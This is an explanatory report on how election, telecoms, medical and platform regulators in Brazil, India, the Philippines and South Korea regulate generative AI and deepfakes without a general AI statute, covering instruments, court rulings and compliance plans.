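# Sectoral regulators making generative AI rules without a general AI statute

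## What does it mean to regulate AI without a general AI law?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A legislature can regulate it by passing a general AI statute, which covers AI across sectors and which lawyers also call horizontal legislation. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Many countries have no such statute, but they do have sector regulators, public bodies with legal authority over one field such as elections, broadcasting or banking. A number of these regulators have written rules for generative AI. Each relied on its existing mandate, the power that a constitution or statute had given it before the technology appeared.

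A country without a general AI law still has many laws that apply to AI. For India, Mondaq's *India's Multilayered, Decentralised and Principle-Driven AI Governance Framework* lists the Information Technology Act of 2000, the data protection act of 2023 and the consumer protection act of 2019, along with sector frameworks from bodies such as the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. Brazil looks similar. The law firm TozziniFreire's survey, *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), describes separate AI rules for doctors and for telecoms companies.

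A regulator cannot give itself new powers. An election commission can regulate campaign advertisements, but it would struggle to justify a rule about hiring software. A court can strike down a rule it finds ultra vires, meaning beyond the powers of the body that made it.

### How a regulator acts on an old power

The simplest way to regulate AI without a general AI law is to interpret an existing rule as covering it. Philippine election law already made it an offence to spread false and alarming reports in order to disrupt an election or confuse voters. In September 2024, the country's Commission on Elections (COMELEC) applied that offence to deepfakes, which are synthetic audio or video that make a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Under COMELEC's *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technologies* (2024), a person who makes or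 spreads a deepfake as campaign disinformation may be committing the offence. Whether the old law covers deepfakes is open to argument, since much of its text concerns matters such as the printing of ballots and the transfer of polling places.

Interpreting existing law can also leave people unsure how it applies to them. A member of India's parliament asked in 2026 whether chatbots count as "intermediaries", the online services that Indian law shields from liability for what their users post. According to Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the minister replied that the law is technology-neutral and that the answer depends on the nature of the service and what the AI system does. This gives a company that runs a chatbot little guidance on whether it is protected.

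A regulator that wants more precision can issue a delegated rule, which is a binding rule it makes under power that the legislature or the constitution gave it. Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine adopted one in February 2026. As TozziniFreire explains, the rule leaves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment with the physician and bars AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient.

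Publishing guidance takes less legal effort. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which Digital India announced as a framework for "safe, inclusive, and responsible AI adoption across sectors". These guidelines cover every sector, but an election commission or a banking supervisor can publish the same kind of document for its own field.

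The remaining method is to attach conditions to a licence. Broadcasters and banks need official permission to operate, and whoever controls the permission can set terms. The Philippine constitution, for example, lets COMELEC regulate how the holders of media franchises and permits use them during an election period. A commission with that power could require a television station to label synthetic footage of a candidate, and the station would have a lot to lose by refusing. But the method only works on companies that need a licence, and developers of image generators usually don't.

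Some of what regulators do with AI doesn't fit any of these methods. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, runs a sandbox in which three selected companies test AI products under its direct supervision, including a medical assistant and a system that manages railway traffic. The sandbox lets the authority see problems early, but it creates no new duties for anyone outside the three companies.

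### Binding and non-binding instruments

An instrument is binding if breaking it is itself unlawful, which may lead to a fine, a prosecution, or an order to take something down. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (Tribunal Superior Eleitoral, or TSE) runs elections and judges election disputes, and its campaign rules are binding. Under the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), when a campaign uses synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered) without the required label, the platform must remove it immediately, either on its own initiative or on a judge's order.

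An advisory or guideline sets out what a regulator expects but is not binding, and ignoring it usually carries no penalty of its own. The regulator can still cite it when arguing that a company broke an older binding duty, such as a duty to act with care, and can later turn it into a rule. A non-binding expectation may matter almost as much as a binding one to a bank, because its supervisor examines it regularly, but it hardly matters to an anonymous account that posts fake videos.

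A document's title does not reliably show whether it is hard or soft law. COMELEC called its 2024 resolution "guidelines", yet a candidate who breaks them can be ordered to explain and then face a complaint for an election offence. The resolution is much softer for platforms. COMELEC asks them to take a video down and, if they refuse, refers a complaint to other agencies.

A binding rule can also be weak because it is vague. Brazil's telecoms regulator, Anatel, wrote eight AI principles into its general regulation in April 2025, and TozziniFreire classes them as mandatory. They include pluralism and sustainability, but an inspector would probably struggle to determine whether a phone company had fallen short on pluralism.

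India's rules for online platforms have a less direct penalty. Amendments that took effect on 20 February 2026 gave intermediaries duties on synthetic content, which CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India* calls the country's first binding obligations specific to AI. A platform that neglects these duties risks losing its legal shield against claims over material its users posted.

### Why elections, broadcasting and finance came early

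Generative AI made it easy to imitate a person's face or voice and to produce convincing text in bulk. Election, broadcasting and financial regulators already dealt with older versions of these problems. Philippine law, for instance, already made campaign propaganda subject to truth in advertising and to COMELEC's supervision, so a fake clip of a candidate was a new form of something the commission already policed. Broadcasters already answered to an authority for what they aired. Banks already practised model risk management, the controls a financial firm applies to the models it relies on, such as keeping an inventory of models and testing them before use. A supervisor could treat a language model as one more entry in that inventory.

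These regulators also know whom they regulate. Candidates register, and stations and banks hold licences, so regulators have a list of people to send a new rule to. The company behind a general-purpose chatbot was on no such list, which is partly why its duties remained unclear for longer.

Election bodies also had deadlines. Brazil's elections law gives the TSE until 5 March of an election year to issue its instructions, and the reporting judge signed the 2026 resolution on the evening of 3 March. COMELEC adopted its resolution about eight months before the May 2025 vote. An approaching election can hurry a legislature too. South Korea's parliament passed its election deepfake ban in December 2023, less than four months before a general election, so election dates may explain some of the speed that people credit to regulators.

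### The four main countries

The table lists the main instruments in Brazil, India, the Philippines and South Korea. India has two rows because its Election Commission issues advisories while MeitY makes binding rules for platforms.

| Country | Body | Instrument | Legal source | Binding? | General AI statute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Superior Electoral Court (TSE) | Resolution 23.610 of 2019, with AI amendments of 2024 and 2026 | Electoral Code, art. 23 IX; Law 9.504/1997, arts. 57-J and 105 | Yes | No; a bill was before the Chamber of Deputies in October 2026 |
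| India | Election Commission | Advisories to political parties on synthetic content | Constitution, art. 324 | No penalty of their own | No; a promised consultation paper was late in December 2026 |
| India | MeitY (a ministry) | Information technology amendment rules of 2026 | Information Technology Act, 2000 | Yes, for intermediaries | As above |
| Philippines | COMELEC | Resolution 11064 of 2024 | Constitution, art. IX-C; Omnibus Election Code, s. 261(z)(11); Fair Elections Act, s. 13 | Yes, despite the title "guidelines" | No; a bill was in drafting in July 2026, and an executive order followed in November |
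| South Korea | National Assembly; the National Election Commission applies the ban | Amendment to the Public Official Election Act, 2023 | Itself an act of parliament | Yes, with criminal penalties | Yes; the AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026 |

Of the three countries without a general AI statute, Brazil has come closest to passing one. Its Senate unanimously approved Bill 2338/2023 on 10 December 2024. The Chamber of Deputies planned to vote on the bill on 27 May 2026 but did not. By July, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), the vote had been postponed until after that year's elections, while companies had to meet the TSE's demands immediately. The bill was still in the Chamber on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação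 da IA é analisada* (2026).

In December 2025 India's government still preferred to rely on existing acts as far as possible, but it changed its mind during 2026. By July its top information technology official, S. Krishnan, was telling reporters that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026). Krishnan, who had used the earlier approach himself, explained that existing law had been adequate for the initial concerns about deepfakes but might not be for what came next. On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to those developments.

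In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed Executive Order 131 on 12 November 2026. Newsbytes.PH's *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy* (2026) describes the order as adopting a national AI governance framework. Congress did not pass it, and it mainly coordinates government agencies, but it is easy to mistake for a general AI law because it covers many sectors and creates a council that reports to the president. A separate AI bill was still being drafted in July, when *Proposed AI bill gains momentum in Congress* (2026) reported that more of the bill's provisions dealt with building AI than with restricting it.

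In a discussion of regulation without a general AI law, South Korea is better treated as a contrast to the other three countries, although people often group them together because all four have rules on AI in election campaigns. The other three acted by resolution or advisory, while South Korea's ban came from the legislature rather than from a regulator reinterpreting its existing powers. The National Assembly amended the election act on 20 December 2023 to ban deepfake campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*. Because the ban is in a statute, an accused person cannot argue that an election commission exceeded its powers by creating it, though a constitutional challenge remains possible. South Korea has also had a general AI law since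 January 2026.

### Four tests for comparing the two approaches

Whether sector rules are a good substitute for a general AI statute depends on what one wants from them. This report compares the two on speed, legal durability, enforcement and coverage.

Speed is how long a body takes to turn a proposal into a binding duty, measured in months from the first published draft or filed bill to the day the rule takes effect. Brazil's Bill 2338, which dates from 2023, had not taken effect by October 2026. Counting from the first draft or bill leaves out the time a government waited before proposing anything, so India would look faster than it was if it drafted a law quickly in 2027.

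Legal durability is a rule's capacity to stay in force. A rule counts as durable here if its duty still binds people two years after taking effect. It fails if a court has annulled or suspended it, or if it has expired. Expiry counts because election bodies often write rules for one election at a time. COMELEC limited its resolution to the 2025 national and local elections and the parliamentary elections in the Bangsamoro region, so its duties end with those elections even if no court reviews them.

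Enforcement concerns what happens to people who break the rule. This report measures it by the share of recorded complaints that end in a penalty or a compulsory removal. Removals that a platform makes voluntarily at the regulator's request do not count, which somewhat disadvantages bodies like COMELEC that rely largely on such requests. Where an agency does not publish its complaints, the report uses individual cases instead.

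Coverage is the range of AI uses that the rules reach, measured here as the share of a fixed list of ten uses that have at least one binding rule specific to AI. The ten uses are campaign advertising, news broadcasting, telecoms services, bank lending, medical diagnosis, hiring, school assessment, policing, welfare decisions and general-purpose chatbots. In Brazil, campaign advertising, telecoms services and medical diagnosis clearly meet this test, while chatbots meet it only in part. The TSE's 2026 resolution bars chatbots from ranking or recommending candidates, giving opinions or voting preferences, and favouring or disfavouring anyone politically in their answers. It also bars them from making sexual images of candidates and writing election advertising that amounts to political violence against women. But these election rules do not cover what a chatbot tells people about their health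 or money. The electoral, telecoms and medical rules do not cover hiring software, so a job applicant whom such software rejects has to rely on Brazil's general law.

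## How did Brazil's electoral court regulate generative AI?

Brazil has a separate branch of the judiciary for elections. Its highest court, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), has seven judges, called ministers, and sits above the regional electoral courts and local electoral judges. The ministers write detailed campaign rules before an election, in the form of resolutions, and later judge people accused of breaking them. Most countries give these two jobs to different bodies. In March 2026 the ministers voted for a set of AI rules, and in September six of the same seven decided what counts as a deepfake in a campaign.

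The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) put all its AI rules in Resolution 23.610 of 2019, the standing code on campaign advertising. It has amended the code twice with AI in mind, through Resolution 23.732 of 27 February 2024, in time for that year's municipal elections, and Resolution 23.755 of 2 March 2026, in time for the general election in October. Both amendments inserted new articles between existing ones, which is why some articles have labels such as 9-B and 9-C.

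### What the court wrote in 2024

Under Article 9-B, anyone who uses AI in campaign material to create, replace, omit, blend or overlay images or sounds, or to change their speed, must say so explicitly and prominently and name the technology. On printed material, the notice must appear on every page or side that contains AI content. The duty applies even if the material isn't misleading, so a mayor who illustrates a leaflet with an AI picture of a real hospital must still label the picture.

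Article 9-C contains two bans, and how they relate has been much disputed in court. Its opening paragraph forbids campaigns from using fabricated or manipulated content to spread demonstrably false or decontextualised facts that could upset the election's balance or damage its integrity. A complainant relying on this ban must show both falsity and potential harm.

Paragraph 1 is stricter. It forbids synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or hurt a candidacy. The ban applies whether the person is living, dead or fictitious, and even if the person consented. There is no mention of falsity or harm. Paragraph 1 covers only audio and video, so the deepfake ban does not apply to a fake photograph, but the labelling duty and the opening paragraph do.

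This article carries the heaviest penalty in the AI rules. Under paragraph 2, a breach counts as abuse of political power and misuse of the media, and a candidate can lose their registration or, after winning, their seat. According to Reuters' *Brazil Justice Moraes warns political candidates not to use AI against opponents*, Alexandre de Moraes, who headed the TSE at the time, told candidates before the municipal elections that anyone who attacked an opponent with AI could lose the right to run or have their mandate revoked. The penalties in the leading cases have been much lighter.

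The 2024 amendments also imposed duties on providers, the companies that run social networks, search engines and similar services. Article 9-D requires them to have a policy on political content and a channel for complaints, and to assess in each election year how their service affects the integrity of the vote. They must also stop the paid promotion and monetisation of notoriously false claims that could affect the election. Under article 9-E, a provider that fails to immediately take down the kinds of content it lists during the electoral period shares liability with whoever posted them.

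### What the court added in 2026

AI fakes had become much more common by the time the court revised its rules. *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (Agência Brasil, 2026) reports a 308% rise, to about four times the 2024 level, from a study by the fact-checking agency Observatório Lupa. The exact rate should be treated with some caution, because a fact-checker's figures depend partly on what it chooses to check. The study came out on 5 February 2026, one day after the TSE held a public hearing on its draft amendments. Kassio Nunes Marques, the minister in charge of the draft, counted 326 suggestions on the advertising rules. The ministers adopted his text unanimously on 2 March.

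The most visible addition is a blackout from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, during which nobody may publish, republish or pay to promote new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure. The blackout applies even to content that is labeled and complies with every other rule. Nunes Marques wanted to prevent unwelcome surprises in the most critical days of the election. The reasoning, according to a July interview in Correio Braziliense (2026), is that a forged video can reach millions of people within minutes, while a removal order or an official denial takes longer, and by then the damage is often irreversible.

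The ban applies to "new" content, so a synthetic video from the previous week can apparently stay up. It is already hard for a platform to tell whether AI made a video, and to apply this rule it also needs to know when the video first appeared.

Article 28 bans chatbots from ranking or recommending candidates, even when a user asks for a recommendation. The stated aim is to keep algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. There is a reasonable case for the ban, because rivals can answer a newspaper's public endorsement but can't see the advice a chatbot gives to one voter. But the rule also blocks a voter who describes her views and wants to know which candidate comes closest to them. It is also hard to separate information from ranking, since a chatbot can presumably still describe the candidates' programmes but has to list one of them first.

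Normally, the person who complains about a video has to prove that it breaks the rules, which may require technical analysis that a small campaign can't afford. Article 9-I now lets a judge reverse this burden, giving reasons, when the technical difficulty of proving manipulation makes the complainant's task excessively onerous. The accused then has to show how and at which stages of production AI was used, and that the information is true. The reversal is at the judge's discretion, which matters for people who made a joke video on a phone and kept no record of how they made it. Another new article lets electoral courts sign agreements with universities for forensic help.

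The Tribunal Superior Eleitoral also widened the list in article 9-E, so platforms now share liability for synthetic content that lacks a label or falls under one of the bans if they don't remove it at once. Once a platform knows of an order against one post, it must also remove identical or substantially equivalent posts without waiting for another order. Platforms may remove too much to be safe. The court included some protection against this where providers must act without a judge, as with unproven claims that discredit the voting machines. Providers must tell the user why the post was removed and offer an appeal, and its author can ask a court to restore it.

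The advertising rules do not cover messages that individuals send consensually, in private or in restricted groups. A deepfake shared in family chat groups is therefore largely outside the rules until someone posts it publicly.

Nunes Marques told his colleagues that the amendments were not meant to threaten or punish people who take part in elections. He said the court was loosening the rules for campaigning in the physical world, such as by expressly allowing leaflets in parks and squares, while setting firm limits online, where algorithms and manipulation are common. Some campaigns may disagree with that description because the blackout and the chatbot ban are severe.

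### Compliance plans and Ordinance 463

Article 125-B, also new in 2026, requires providers to write compliance plans explaining to the court how they will meet their duties. It left the details to the president of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE). Nunes Marques, who held that post by July, signed *Portaria TSE nº 463* (2026), or Ordinance 463, on 27 July. The ordinance took effect on 30 July and set providers a deadline of 16 August, seventeen days later.

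The duty applies to services on which users share political content, to messaging services with public channels or open groups, and to services that let users generate synthetic content. A provider has to file a plan if it has more than five million monthly active users in Brazil, counting all the services of its corporate group. A little-used chatbot is therefore covered if it belongs to a large social media company, while an independent image generator with four million users is not. The court can still demand a simplified plan from a smaller service that has a significant effect on the election. The duty does not apply to email, closed video meetings, non-profit encyclopedias, open-source code platforms, or services that mainly carry licensed or edited material.

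For every measure, the plan must give a deadline, an expected result and a path towards that result. Under the ordinance, a provider can't present the legal duty itself as the expected result, make generic promises, or rely solely on its own word to show that a measure works. Providers can choose their technical methods, and there are no quotas for removals.

A company with a chatbot must describe in its plan the safeguards that keep the chatbot from favouring a candidate, recommending a vote or producing sexual images of candidates. It must also explain how it detects and blocks users who try to get around the safeguards, and how often it tests the safeguards before and during the election period. For the blackout, the plan must describe an automatic switch that blocks content despite differences in location or system clock, which matter because Brazil spans several time zones. It must also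 include a manual fallback with a maximum shutoff time.

The plans have a public and a restricted layer. The public layer must state at least that each measure exists, what it does, which duty it serves and an aggregate figure for how far it has achieved its result. The restricted layer, which only designated TSE staff may read, can hold test methods, logs, detailed data and technical parameters if publishing them could weaken the measure or reveal trade secrets. A provider can also withhold information from the court itself, citing trade secrecy, a foreign legal prohibition or technical impossibility. If the court's president rejects the reason, the court records a partial failure and publishes which item the provider withheld.

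The results of chatbot safety tests belong entirely to the restricted layer. This is partly sensible, because publishing prompts that defeat a safeguard would help people defeat it. But voters then can't learn from those results how often a company's chatbot recommended a candidate in the company's own tests.

Ordinance 463 contains no fine of its own. A provider that misses the deadline gets a notice to file within five working days. Until it files, the court lists it as a defaulter on its website, can demand the same information from it directly, and won't grant it the registration required to sell paid promotion of political content. Being denied registration hurts a platform that sells election advertising. A chatbot company that sells none has little to lose except reputation, although parties and candidates can still take it to court under the elections law.

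Timing was the other weakness. Providers could get provisional registration by filing a plan by 16 August, whatever its quality. The court could then ask for clarifications or changes, but it had to allow at least ten working days for each reply, which left time for about three exchanges with each provider before the first round of voting on 4 October. Providers have until 19 December 2026 to report how their measures performed, so much of the evidence about the plans will arrive only after the election.

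### The deepfake ban in court

The rulings that have shaped the ban concern people who posted or showed videos. The strictest reading of the ban comes from a case in the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, a state capital in the northeast. Evandro Leitão, who won the race, posted a TikTok video with AI-altered speech in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to say they were "closed with Leitão", meaning that they backed him. A local judge fined him R$15,000, but the regional court of Ceará cancelled the fine because it did not believe that such a video could help or harm a candidacy.

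At the TSE, a single minister restored the fine, and Leitão appealed to the full court. According to the Superior Electoral Court's judgment in *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), he argued that the video was an obvious joke with crude editing, that the Supreme Court protects satire and exaggeration, and that regional courts had required a deepfake to look believable. He also argued that paragraph 1 of article 9-C should apply only where the conditions of the opening paragraph hold, because it is part of an article about false facts that can do harm.

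All seven ministers rejected this on 8 May 2026. They held that the ban in paragraph 1 has an "objective nature", meaning that falsifying digital content for electoral purposes violates it even without proof that the content could mislead a voter. They cited two earlier decisions by single members of the court that took the same view, including one in which André Mendonça upheld a fine over a fake endorsement by Donald Trump.

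The Superior Electoral Court based the fine on article 57-D of the elections law, not on the AI rules. That article penalises anonymous campaigning online, and the court also applies it to other abuses of free expression. The final ruling came nineteen months after the vote. A R$15,000 fine that late is probably bearable for someone who won the mayor's office, and it may not do much to deter future candidates.

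An objective rule is simple to apply because judges don't have to guess what voters would believe, which is difficult in the middle of a campaign. But it also covers jokes that fool nobody, and by the summer of 2026 some ministers were looking for a way to avoid this.

A case about labels shows Mendonça's approach. On 13 June, federal deputy Lindbergh Farias posted an Instagram video of a fictional football match in which "Lula's team" beat its political opponents. The figures resembled President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Farias and Flávio Bolsonaro, the senator who was about to run against Lula. The caption linked the Bolsonaro family to militias. The video had about 30,600 views when Bolsonaro's Liberal Party (PL) complained.

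The full court endorsed Mendonça's narrow order on 14 August in the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). The order gave Instagram 24 hours to take the post down and barred Farias from reposting it without a clear AI label. Mendonça stressed that satire and football metaphors are ordinary politics and that Farias remained free to attack his opponents. He justified the removal on the grounds that the images looked real enough to confuse part of the public and carried no AI notice. He thought a playful tone didn't remove the risk, because people watch short videos quickly and without context. He refused the party's request to block copies automatically across platforms, since that could also block journalism and commentary about the dispute.

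Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the removal, but on different grounds. In his view, a synthetic clip is false as soon as it attributes to someone words they never spoke, even flattering ones, because voters should decide based on what people really said and did. He would have found a breach of both the labelling duty and the deepfake ban without asking whether the clip might fool anyone.

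The same disagreement arose again within weeks over a much more important video. In July, at the São Paulo convention where the PL made Flávio Bolsonaro its presidential candidate, an AI version of his father, the former president Jair Bolsonaro, urged the audience to support his son. Jair Bolsonaro was under a 27-year prison sentence for leading a coup attempt. Moraes thought the video might have disobeyed a judicial decision, and the left-wing federation behind Lula complained to the TSE that it was an illegal deepfake and amounted to campaigning before the permitted date. According to Correio Braziliense (2026), the defence said the video had explicit watermarks and compared the technique to the paper dolls and masks that campaigns have always used. The newspaper also reported that Nunes Marques, whom Jair Bolsonaro had appointed to the Supreme Court, thought that the use of AI could not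 be criminalised.

On 25 August Mendonça proposed reserving the word "deepfake" for audio and video realistic enough to create a false impression of authenticity (Fonseca, 2026, *Mendonça propõe ao TSE critério para definir deepfake nas eleições*). The court adopted a version of this on 1 September. According to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), a deepfake must now be realistic enough to simulate a real recording, and its purpose must be to create, reproduce or alter a person's image, voice or statement. The ministers also voted five to two to limit the deepfake ban to electoral advertising. They held by four to three that streaming a party convention online doesn't automatically turn an endorsement made there into early campaigning. Whether it does depends on the content, language, audience and context.

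The federation lost four to three. Nunes Marques, Mendonça, Dias Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira voted against it, while Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha dissented. AFP's *Brazil's Flavio Bolsonaro cleared after AI video of father backing election bid* (2026) calls this an acquittal, while Meio News more narrowly calls it the rejection of an urgent request.

News reports also disagree about what the five-to-two vote was for. AP's *See the world in vertical* reports it as a vote on the definition of a deepfake, and Meio News as a vote on the limit on the ban's scope. AP's account of the reasoning suggests that the realism test may not have decided the case. According to AP, the court found that the video was not a political advertisement for public airing because it was made for a private event before the official candidacy.

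The September ruling is hard to reconcile with the Leitão judgment. Three of the four ministers in the majority had voted in May to uphold Leitão's fine, and only one seat on the court had changed hands in between. Leitão's main defence was that his video was crude and obviously a joke, which the court dismissed as irrelevant in May but which would have been a serious argument four months later. One could argue that a judge can require that a video be realistic without requiring proof that it could mislead voters, but that distinction doesn't explain why the court dismissed Leitão's defence.

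The underlying disagreement is about what makes a political deepfake wrong. If the wrong is deception, a realism test makes sense, and a clumsy deepfake of Tom Cruise is harmless. If the wrong is attributing an invented statement to someone, the quality of the imitation doesn't matter much, and neither does consent. Paragraph 1 fits the second view better, since it covers fictitious people and people who gave permission, who are not obvious victims of deception. The first view is easier to reconcile with freedom of expression, and under it judges would not have to police cartoons.

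Before the vote, Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 election cases, including some over videos that simulated political support and polls that never took place. A realism test probably helps defendants whose videos were cartoonish, but it does little for someone who made a convincing fake news bulletin.

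### Counting the cases

The largest count of decisions comes from the Observatory of Elections and Technology at CEDIS, a research centre of the law school IDP, working with the legal search company Jusbrasil. They identified 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356% rise in 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026).

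The count of 403 decisions begins four years before the 2024 ban, so some of them may rest on older law. Any comparison with 2025 would show a jump even if people's behaviour had stayed the same, because Brazil had no regular elections that year. Most importantly, the count doesn't show what share of complaints ended in a fine or a compulsory removal, because a decision is not necessarily a penalty. The September ruling is a deepfake decision, but nobody was punished.

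In a University of Brasília dissertation, Azevedo examined 101 regional-court judgments from the 2024 municipal elections to see whom the deepfakes targeted, what they contained and how the judges justified their findings. She concluded that deepfakes against women candidates are also a form of political gender violence. The 2026 amendments address this by making platforms share liability for political violence against women and barring AI systems from producing sexual images of candidates.

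### Criticism from election lawyers

A working group of election lawyers from ABRADEP, an association for electoral and political law, argued in a paper on the legal news site Migalhas that the rules treat the same tools, with the same potential for harm, differently. Deepfakes are banned outright, while other generated content mostly needs a label. In the group's view, the deepfake rule suited a time when deepfakes were the most accessible tool for attacking an opponent, but generative AI has since become a more common and convenient way to do the same damage.

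Judging by its stated reasons, the court sees the labelling rule and the ban as serving different purposes. Labels let voters recognise artificial material while leaving campaigns free to use it, which Nunes Marques connected with freedom of expression and transparency. The ban is for cases where a label is not enough. Azevedo Marques's opinion in the football case gives the best argument for it, which is that an invented statement distorts the debate even if it is labelled.

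The September ruling partly addresses the lawyers' objection, because whether a video is allowed now depends more on how real it looks than on how it was made. Still images remain an odd exception. A campaign can generate a photorealistic picture of a rival shaking hands with a businessman and publish it until the blackout begins, as long as it labels the picture and claims nothing false. A realistic video of the same handshake in an advertisement would be illegal from the start.

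## How does India's Election Commission regulate AI in campaigns?

The Election Commission of India, which runs elections to the national parliament and state legislatures, has responded to generative AI mainly by sending advisories to political parties, in May 2024, January 2025 and October 2025. Unlike Brazil's electoral court, it does not judge people who break its campaign rules. Police investigate election offences and ordinary courts try them.

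### What each advisory added

The first advisory came on 6 May 2024, during a general election. BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal* reports that a week earlier, a delegation from the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), led by the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had asked the Commission for urgent measures against deepfakes. Daily Excelsior's *Remove Fake Content Within 3 Hours* mentions deepfakes of both the BJP home minister, Amit Shah, and Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party.

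The Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024) largely reminded parties of existing law. It told them not to publish deepfakes, to remove any within three hours of learning about them, and to warn the party member responsible. Parties also had to report fake accounts to the platforms, and could take persistent problems to the Grievance Appellate Committee, a government panel that hears appeals against platforms' decisions. Parties could still use AI, and the advisory did not ask them to label what they made with it.

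The Election Commission first asked parties to label AI content in its second advisory, on 16 January 2025, shortly before an election in Delhi. ThePrint's *Label campaign material generated using AI* (2025) reported that the request covered any image, video or audio that AI had generated or significantly altered, with labels such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content". It also applied to candidates and "star campaigners", the well-known speakers whom a party nominates to tour for it. In the passage quoted in Storyboard18's *Election Commission's advisory to political parties*, the Commission only "advises" parties to take "necessary measures for prominent labelling", which leaves them to decide what counts as prominent.

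The third advisory, issued on 24 October 2025, thirteen days before voting began in Bihar, settled that question. A label must cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image or video, and in a video it must sit at the top of the screen. In an audio clip, the notice must fill the first 10% of the running time, so a thirty-second recording opens with a three-second notice, which is lost if someone cuts the opening before forwarding the clip.

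The advisory also requires the party to name whoever generated the material, either in the caption or in the metadata (descriptive information stored inside the file). A party can therefore comply by putting the name in the metadata, where few voters will look.

In a separate clause, the Commission tells parties not to publish or forward unlawful content that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent, in a way reasonably likely to mislead voters, according to Deccan Herald. The clause applies only if the person did not consent and the content is likely to mislead, whereas Brazil's ban on deepfakes in campaign advertising applies even to people who agreed. An Indian candidate can use a labelled clone of her own voice to greet voters in a language she doesn't speak.

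The three-hour removal duty appears again, but it covers content that someone notices or reports on official party handles. It doesn't mention supporters' accounts, through which much campaign material circulates.

Parties must keep internal records of all their AI-generated campaign material. According to Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025), the records must include the creator's details and timestamps, so that the Commission can check them. This could be the most useful clause for investigators, since the hardest thing to establish about a fake is often who made it, but a party that makes a deceptive clip has an obvious reason not to record it.

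The October advisory applies to all general elections and by-elections until further orders, according to Business Today's *ECI mandates clear labelling of AI-generated content in political campaigns* (2025). Unless the Commission withdraws it, the advisory will still apply in 2027, when the seven states listed in Nanjappa's *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur* (2026) go to the polls.

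### The law beneath an advisory

The October advisory cites article 324 of the Constitution, which gives the Commission the "superintendence, direction and control" of elections. The article is broad and names no penalties, and the courts have had to determine the limits of the power it grants.

The Model Code of Conduct is a set of campaign rules that the parties agreed to. It applies from the day the Commission announces an election until the results. The Code is not a statute, but the Commission enforces it with notices, public censure and temporary campaign bans. In April 2019, it barred Yogi Adityanath, the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh, from campaigning for 72 hours over a speech. Under a 1968 order on party symbols, the Commission can also suspend a party's official recognition for defying its lawful directions, though that would be a drastic response to a missing label.

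Courts impose penalties under ordinary legislation. Under section 123(4) of the Representation of the People Act of 1951, a false statement about a candidate's personal character or conduct can be a "corrupt practice", for which a High Court can cancel a winner's election. Criminal law also covers some false statements. Spreading rumours that stir up hostility between social groups was an offence under the penal code, punishable by up to three years in prison, and Vision IAS (2024) lists it among the provisions behind the May 2024 advisory. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, which replaced the penal code in July 2024, keeps the offence.

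Platforms' duties are instead set out in the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which MeitY, the information technology ministry, made under the Information Technology Act of 2000. Under section 79(3)(b) of the Act, a platform loses its immunity from liability for users' posts if it leaves unlawful material up after the government has notified it. An October 2025 amendment to Rule 3(1)(d), which governs those notices, allows only senior officers to send them and requires them to give reasons. MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* presents the change as a gain in transparency and accountability.

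### The 2026 amendment on synthetic content

MeitY published a draft on AI labels two days before the Commission's October advisory, and the advisory closely resembles that draft, including its 10% figure. MeitY's final version appeared on 10 February 2026 and took effect ten days later. It replaced the 10% figure with a standard of "prominent visibility" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Parties must therefore still meet a numerical standard that does not apply to the platforms showing their videos.

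The amendment covers "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* defines this as audio or visual material created or altered by computer so that it appears real, and that shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. The definition excludes routine editing and the good-faith preparation of documents or teaching material. Brazil's court adopted a similar realism test seven months later. The Commission's advisory requires a label on any AI-generated or AI-altered campaign image, audio or video, whether or not it seems real. An AI cartoon of a rival as a crocodile needs a label under the advisory, but the Rules probably don't require the platform to add one.

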